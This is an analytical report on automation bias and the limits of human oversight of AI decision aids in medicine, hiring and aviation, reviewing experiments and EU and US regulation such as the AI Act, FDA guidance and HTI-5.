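Explaining an AI's advice can make people more willing to accept it when it is wrong. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with an AI's help. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the decision was easy, but helped less as decisions became harder and tended to increase reliance on wrong advice in the hardest cases. In a second experiment, with 34 people and an image recognition task, explanations had no significant effect.

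This is likely because highlighted words help only readers who can already judge whether those words are good evidence. A reader who doesn't know what a paralegal does may miss that the AI relied on the wrong phrase and take the highlighting as proof.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can help with hard tasks, which seems to contradict this. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task. A route drawn through a complicated maze is easy to check even though the maze is hard to solve. A coloured patch on an X-ray is often hard to check, which may be why image explanations didn't reliably help in Jabbour's experiment.

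Before buying software that explains its advice, a hospital could give staff a set of cases in which some of the advice is wrong and compare their decisions with and without the explanations. Asking staff whether the explanations are helpful would be cheaper but could mislead, since a persuasive explanation of wrong advice may also feel helpful.

### Training and the West Point comparison

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone in the public sample had attended university and was 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

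| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. By their measure, cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias but just as reluctant to follow correct advice.

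The count of rejected correct advice is hard to interpret. It covers 44.4% of all rounds, but the advice was correct in only about half of them, so the count includes nearly nine in ten rounds with correct advice. People can't have started with a wrong answer anywhere near that often, since there were only two options and cadets had scored 77% in practice. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which people kept a right answer that the advice confirmed. This harmless agreement probably makes up more of the cadets' figure than of the public's, because the public scored only 52% in practice. Cadets may in fact have been more willing to accept useful corrections, but this can't be determined from the published totals.

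The study doesn't show that training caused the difference in automation bias either. Cadets knew more about AI, more of them were men, and the researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after the public. The gap remained after adjusting for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to military training. The experiment also measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a problem the machine missed.

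Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testing is a good reason for trust in real life, but in this experiment the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. A supplier's unfounded assurance might sway cadets in the same way.

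Training in AI was not enough to protect the doctors in the diagnostic trial described earlier. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues recommend simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians practise deciding when to question or override it. They point to airline pilots, who must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years under EU rules. Similar training would take clinicians away from patients. The proposal also still needs a trial that counts how often clinicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

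### Practice without the aid, and lower workload

Ong and colleagues also propose that clinicians do a minimum number of cases without AI, and that hospitals introduce unannounced periods without it. Airline pilots already keep up their manual flying skills on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Unaided cases would also give the hospital a baseline for each clinician.

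Patients whose cases are read without the software may lose its benefits, such as the detection of extra cancers in the MASAI trial. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by running the software after the unaided reading, or by using old cases with known outcomes.

A lower workload should leave more time for checking. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied more on the machine when they worked against a countdown. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward people for handling more cases. All of these measures require more staff or reduce output.

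Breaks may not be enough to prevent the bias. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people each did 50 tasks with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. As they went on, both groups relied more on wrong advice and spent less time on each decision. Familiarity with the software may matter as much as tiredness, so a rested operator who has used it for a year could still check its advice too little.

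Hospitals can also lower the workload by raising the threshold for alerts, but this can widen the gap between groups, as in the earlier example.

### Why both kinds of rejection count

A measure that makes people more sceptical of advice can do more harm than good. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment made far more errors by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, so more scepticism could have prevented few of their errors.

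The earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which half of the machine's errors fell on one group of 100 people, shows how the trade-off affects groups differently. Suppose the hospital introduces a measure that reduces harmful switching from 40% to 20% of 80 cases but reduces helpful switching from 60% to 40% of 130 cases.

| | Before the measure | After the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 32 | 16 |
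| Errors corrected | 78 | 52 |
| Right in all 1,000 cases | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| Right in the group of 100 | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| Right in the other 900 cases | 91.7% | 89.8% |

The measure prevents 16 errors and causes 26, so overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the gap between the groups shrinks from about 20.5 points to 12. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this smaller gap and make the measure look like a failure. Counting only negative consultations would also hide it, but would make the measure look like a success.

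Whether that is worth ten more errors depends on how serious the errors are and who suffers them. The hospital wouldn't face this choice if the measure helped operators distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. If harmful switching fell to 20% and helpful switching stayed at 60%, overall accuracy would rise to 91.2%, and accuracy for the group of 100 would reach 79.1%.

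## What do regulators require, and does human oversight meet the need?

EU law will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to help operators stay aware of automation bias, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. US policy relies heavily on clinicians checking the basis of a recommendation, but the federal government has proposed withdrawing a rule that gives them information about how predictive tools were built. Both approaches depend on the person in charge to correct a biased system, and an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals gives reason to doubt that this will happen.

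| Rule | Who must do what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use such systems must put competent people in charge of oversight | Law, with the same dates |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Software makers can see which products the regulator treats as medical devices | Non-binding guidance on a 2016 statute |
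| US certification rule for health records | Developers of certified software must disclose how predictive tools were built and tested | Law, with a proposal to withdraw it |
| EU aviation regulation | The European Commission must consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes aviation rules on AI | Law, but the detailed rules are still to come |

### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and users

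High-risk systems include AI used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and AI in products such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page places the first duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, to interpret, ignore or reverse its output, to stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

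The organisation that uses the system, known as the deployer, has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

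These duties could help an operator reject a single wrong output, but they do less to reveal a bias that shows up only across many cases. Neither article requires a hospital to record radiologists' first judgements or recheck a random sample of unflagged examinations. Six months of logs would also be too short for breast screening, which runs in two-year rounds. However, a hospital must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so deleting screening logs after six months might well break the rule.

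The awareness duty may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause automation bias. The hospital, not the software company, decides how many examinations a radiologist must read in an hour. The analysis also examines how hard the duty will be to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but not whether a tired radiologist remembers the warning. Even operators who remember it may not resist bad advice, as the trial with doctors trained in AI showed.

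Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement seems disproportionate. Number plates aren't biometric data, so the two-person rule wouldn't apply when a plate reader wrongly flags a car as stolen.

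### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

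Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers can keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For software like Vara's, which had ten updates during the German study, the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant. The exemption could discourage suppliers from redesigning a biased model, because a major redesign would end it.

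The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support this knowledge.

Another change lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. A hospital needs such data to compare a model's miss rates between ethnic groups, but the new provision doesn't require it to make the comparison.

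### When US law leaves the checking to clinicians

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a program helps determine whether the program is a medical device. The 2016 statute exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

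The FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions on 29 January 2026. A program that reads mammograms remains a device because it analyses images. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours also remains a device. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some software that predicts longer-term risk from information such as smoking and blood pressure, even if it gives only one recommendation.

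The FDA warns of automation bias, in which clinicians may not check a software recommendation carefully, especially when time is short, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA considers how urgent a decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation.

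For exempt software, the clinician's review in effect replaces the FDA's. This is reasonable if the clinician can check the reasons for each recommendation, for example by comparing a laboratory result with a published guideline. But the clinician's review protects much less against model bias. A doctor could have confirmed every input to the US care-management score without noticing that cost understated how ill Black patients were.

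The fourth condition also concerns what the developer intends, but clinicians may behave differently. Participants in Choudhury's experiment could reject the software's recommendations but accepted half of the wrong ones. Leniency towards single recommendations seems particularly risky, given the earlier finding that automation bias tends to be stronger with specific advice.

### A label for predictive tools, and the plan to remove it

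A separate US rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool to clinicians and hospitals, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic information. Users must be able to find a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compares this disclosure to a nutrition label.

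The federal office responsible for health information technology, ASTP/ONC, has proposed removing the disclosure requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the proposed rule, HTI-5, which would also remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026. If the office adopts it, the requirement would end on the day the final rule takes effect.

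Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons for the change: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is partly convincing, because a doctor can't tell from a list of 31 facts whether a particular score is wrong, and a busy doctor is unlikely to open the list during a consultation.

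But the hospital staff who choose and monitor software also need this information. A label that described a risk score as a prediction of cost might have led someone to ask whether cost was a good measure of illness, even if no doctor read the label at the bedside.

### European aviation rules are still to come

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. The Omnibus extended this obligation to more parts of the EU's main aviation regulation. The Commission can still adapt the requirements to aviation, so they don't yet specify what an airline's dispatchers must be able to see or override.

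The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what "AI trustworthiness" should mean in practice. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed proposed specifications, which did not bind airlines.

The requirements may not cover some flight-planning tools. According to the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely to improve performance or efficiency doesn't qualify. A supplier could therefore argue that a route planner sold to save fuel has no safety function, even though a poor route could take an aircraft close to a storm.

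### What dispatchers and pilots ask for

Dispatchers want international standards that protect their ability to question the software. Their international federation, IFALDA, presented *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025) to that year's Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. According to the paper, one dispatcher in some countries may oversee hundreds of flights a day. In a ten-hour shift, a dispatcher with 300 flights would have two minutes for each, compared with half an hour for a dispatcher with 20, the typical number at Alaska Airlines.

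IFALDA asks for common qualifications, staffing requirements that reflect an operation's complexity, and training in how AI fails. It also wants a "validated human override" for every safety-critical dispatch task. Validation matters because a button that cancels a recommendation is of little use if the dispatcher has no time to find a better route.

The federation also objects that rules differ on who is responsible. Under US and Canadian rules, a licensed dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain, while European rules give it mainly to the captain. IFALDA argues that relying on the captain alone creates a single point of failure, particularly if radio contact is lost.

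The paper contains requests rather than rules, and it gives no error rates for AI tools. Dispatchers also have an interest in arguing that airlines need them, but their concern about workload is consistent with the evidence that people rely more on software when they have less time.

Pilots make similar demands. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) describes a joint position by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. They want AI to present options instead of directives. They also want pilots to be able to override it at all times, and to understand how it produced an option and when it might fail.

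Offering options won't be enough by itself. The poor route to San Antonio was only an option, and pilots were free to plan another.

The pilots' associations also oppose using safety data for surveillance or discipline without collective consent. The safeguard is reasonable, but an airline that wanted to log pilots' first judgements would have to agree with the associations on who could see the records.

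### Does a person in charge correct a biased system?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this in hiring and lending. First, 528 people acting as applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well applicants would do.

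The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The discriminatory models used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a discriminatory one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

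Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but didn't reduce the one for Germans. With the discriminatory model, participants favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

The discriminatory model had this effect even though participants didn't rely on it heavily. When either type of model rated one applicant two grades higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants' own preferences also still influenced their choices. However, the discriminatory model's small influence was enough to reverse the average preference between women and men. Someone who looked only at how often participants disagreed with the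 AI might have missed this and concluded that oversight was working.

These results don't transfer directly to medicine or aviation. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever type of AI they had. This gave them a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. A radiologist has no comparable reason to accept a model that misses more cancers in one group.

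The experiment shows that giving professionals a warning and the power to disagree isn't always enough. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### How oversight can protect the system instead of the public

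Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools. He cites evidence that people often can't do the checking the rules require, so the tool's flaws remain, but having a human reviewer makes it seem safe enough to use. A hospital could, for example, justify buying a biased model by saying that doctors make the final decision.

Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public would have a say in its approval. Institutional oversight is better suited to finding model bias because an institution can compare thousands of outcomes. But institutions can neglect their duties, as the overdue ethical risk assessment in Queensland showed.

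Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that when the whole system fails, the operator may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

A formal right to override can make this worse. If a dispatcher with two minutes per flight accepts a dangerous route, an investigator can point out that the dispatcher was free to reject it. The airline that set the workload and the company that designed the software may then escape scrutiny. The pilots' associations respond to this problem by insisting that anyone accountable for an outcome must have matching control over it.

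### When oversight can work

Human oversight may still be useful despite these problems. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, objects to treating it as a "panacea", which leaves it a role alongside other safeguards. The Straits Times cites airline pilots' training as evidence that the problems can be reduced.

Operators can correct a machine if they have time, information and authority. Roseville's dispatchers have all three when they check number-plate alerts. Oakland's police lack the time, the officers who stopped the rental car in Hercules lacked the information, and UK liver specialists lack the authority to give an organ allocated to a named patient to someone else.

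Article 26 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires that the people overseeing a system have training and authority. It doesn't mention time to review each case, although a regulator could treat that time as part of the "necessary support" that deployers must provide. A hospital could set a maximum number of cases per hour and check whether radiologists still catch planted errors at that pace.

Even under good working conditions, a single operator won't see enough cases to detect a model's bias. Someone else has to examine the pooled records, and that person needs the authority to change the threshold or withdraw the model.
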